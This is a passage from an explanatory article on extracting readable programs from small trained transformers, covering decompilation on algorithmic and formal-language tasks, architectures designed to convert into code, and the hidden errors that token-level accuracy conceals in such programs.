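Huang and colleagues trained models on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. In the formal-language tasks, the model has to list the tokens that may come next. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that did best on long inputs and counted it as generalising if it was at least 90 per cent accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

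| | Decompiled, of those that generalised | Decompiled, of those that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks. Its three algorithmic tasks are parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. The addition model was only 50 per cent accurate even at the lengths it was trained on, so it may have had no working algorithm to extract. One of the three formal languages narrowly missed the cutoff, at 88.3 per cent accuracy.

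Pairs of models trained on the same task make a better comparison. The method decompiled the two-layer copying model, which worked at every tested length. It failed on a four-layer copying model with four heads per layer, which was perfect up to 50 tokens and always wrong beyond 100.

The link between generalisation and decompilation is imperfect. Huang and colleagues also trained ten models from different random seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 yielded programs, but they weren't the same 56. On one task, finding the majority bit in each of three interleaved strings, two models yielded programs although none of the ten generalised. On another, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs.

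Different seeds sometimes led to the same program. All ten models that found the most frequent letter gave the same one, even though their pruned connections differed in seven ways.

### Brackets, sorting and a mechanism that kept changing

One of the formal languages has a single type of bracket, nested at most four deep. The program extracted for it has one attention step, which averages all the tokens so far with equal weight. A feed-forward layer then allows an opening bracket while fewer than four are open, a closing bracket while at least one is open, and the end of the string when none are open. As in the RASP histogram, the layer can recover the token counts from the average by using the start token's share of it.

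Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition Wen and colleagues derived. The programs for maximum depths of 2 and 12 gave opening and closing brackets unequal weights, but the depth-2 program still agreed with its model on every tested string. Because there is only one type of bracket, these models never need to identify which bracket is still open, so they don't show whether training finds the two-layer search Yao and colleagues constructed.

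The sorting model writes its answer one number at a time. At each step, its attention head gives the most weight to the smallest input that is larger than the number just written, and a feed-forward layer sharpens the result into a single choice. When no larger number is left, the attention spreads out, and the feed-forward layer turns this into "end". This program resembles neither the RASP program nor the bucket sort from the experiments by Weiss and colleagues.

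Training can also change a model's program after the model has learned its task. In one version of the copying task, single items can repeat but pairs of neighbours can't, so the model has to match two tokens at once. At step 3,300, the model did this by adding two attention scores, one for each token. Later, a feed-forward layer combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, and attention compared these combinations. Both versions were highly accurate on long inputs, so a researcher comparing the model with a specification for this task could reach a different verdict depending on when in training they made the comparison.

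### What 90 per cent agreement can establish

Huang and colleagues call an extraction successful if the program and the model agree on at least 90 per cent of sampled inputs. To agree on an input, they must match at every scored position, so a single difference in a copied list of 70 items counts as a miss. The program can still differ from the model on up to one input in ten, and random sampling will rarely test unusual inputs.

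Each line of the program comes from an identifiable part of the model that survived the pruning, so the evidence goes beyond matching outputs. But the pruning also tunes its constants to preserve the outputs, and it favours the shortest program that preserves them. If a model had two mechanisms for the same task, the method could delete one and leave the other looking like the whole explanation. In practice, the choice of program was fairly stable. For 10 of 21 models, every pruning run that reached 90 per cent agreement gave the same program.

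Substituting simple matrices can also reduce accuracy. One program for the interleaved task fell from 92 to 80 per cent agreement, and one for counting upwards fell from 94 to 86, so both ended below the threshold. Each task has a second published program, from a different model, that stayed above the threshold.

A failed extraction is harder to interpret, because the model may have no short program or the method's assumptions may be wrong for that model. For the five formal languages where the models generalised but extraction failed, replacing the standard deviation with a constant changed the outputs too much. One of these languages contains the strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Theory predicts that C-RASP, the programming language based on counting, can't express this rule, so at least one of the failures was expected.

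Huang and colleagues ran two checks on the models that had failed. When they pruned these models with normalisation left intact, most still needed a large share of their connections, so normalisation wasn't the only obstacle. They also took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but poor on long inputs, and required the programs to match them only at the shorter lengths. Three of the six could then be simplified, but the other three couldn't, even though they were solving the task at those lengths.

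No one has tried any of this on a full language model. In slides about the work, Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, but they suggest that it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Their main reason for suggesting this is induction heads.

### Models built to be readable

Another way to get a program is to restrict the architecture before training. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a modified transformer that converts automatically into readable code after training. Its residual stream is a list of named variables, each holding a category or a number. An attention head uses a learned matching rule to copy a category from one position or to add up numbers from several, and a feed-forward layer is a lookup table.

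Gradient descent can't choose directly between separate options, so during training each head reads a weighted mixture of variables. A setting called the temperature gradually falls, which concentrates the mixture on one variable. The conversion to Python then keeps only the top choice.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to arithmetic. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number. An attention head copies one number from one position, and a small feed-forward module usually combines two. To recover the program, they test whether each head looks a fixed number of places back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. For each feed-forward module, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that reproduces the module's recorded outputs from its inputs.

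In one task, the inputs are bits and the model has to report whether exactly one of the last two is a 1. The extracted code is full of constants such as 0.41 and 3.57, but it simplifies to

y = x_t + x_{t−1} − 2 x_t x_{t−1}

where x_t is the current bit. Two 1s give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and a 1 and a 0 give 1.

The extracted programs scored 100 per cent, to the nearest per cent, on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they scored 99, 98, 67 and 2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, so these results don't show how often a short formula exists.

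The architecture also affects which algorithm training finds. To output the larger of the last two numbers, the Discrete Transformer usually computed x_{t−1} + ReLU(x_t − x_{t−1}) in a feed-forward module. When Zhang and colleagues removed those modules, an attention head learned to attend to the larger number and copy it. Both programs are correct, but neither shows how an unrestricted transformer would do the task.

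### Errors in readable programs

A program can be readable and still wrong. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 models with the architecture of Friedman and colleagues on nine tasks. Earlier evaluations had counted the share of correct output tokens. Lee and colleagues also counted the share of answers that were correct throughout. For the best model they selected on each task, the two measures sometimes differed widely:

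| Task | Correct tokens | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
| Double histogram | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| List values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Even the histogram program, which scored perfectly, contained an error. Given seven copies of the number 4, it should output 7 at every position, but it outputs 6. One line of its code correctly counts seven 4s, but the list of possible answers stops at 6 because no training example required a 7.

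A separate histogram model with the same architecture failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs. Each of those 42 inputs contained a value that appeared six or seven times. Lee and colleagues added more such inputs to the training data and retrained the model from five seeds. All five new models were correct on every possible input.

The errors in frequency ranking were harder to explain. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, with the most common value first. The original program gives 4, 4, 1. A program trained on more data, with more ties between values, gives 4, 1, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the scores for the second place and separated out the contribution of one count, which was correct in both programs:

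| | Original: 3 (right) | Original: 4 (chosen) | Retrained: 3 (right) | Retrained: 1 (chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.89 | 15.80 | 17.17 | 11.63 |
| The count | −8.58 | −1.45 | −8.13 | 2.14 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 | 9.04 | 13.77 |

In each program, the count's direct contribution moves the right answer from ahead of the chosen one to clearly behind it. This only partly explains the errors, because the right answer came third in both programs, behind another wrong answer as well. The count may also feed into later operations, so subtracting its direct contribution isn't the same as removing it from the program.

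Both programs have more than 2,000 lines of Python and 96 attention and feed-forward components. Anyone can follow the code for a particular input, but Lee and colleagues didn't recover the ranking algorithm as a whole. A short program from Huang and colleagues explains much more than a long one that reproduces its model exactly.

Forcing the model to make discrete choices can also damage what it has learned. Partway through training, while it could still mix variables, one addition model got 90.5 per cent of answers completely right. The program extracted at that point got 14.2 per cent right, and continuing training until the choices were sharp raised this to 56.1 per cent. On the double histogram, all five seeds of an improved version scored above 99.8 per cent during training, but their final programs scored between 32 and 100 per cent.

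Lee and colleagues also used a solver to look for rare errors. For the double histogram, the search took about 100 minutes on inputs of seven tokens, counting the start token. On inputs of eight tokens, it hadn't finished after eight hours, so they ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors. Each extra token multiplies the number of inputs by six, so there would be about 3.7 quadrillion inputs with 20 values after the start token.
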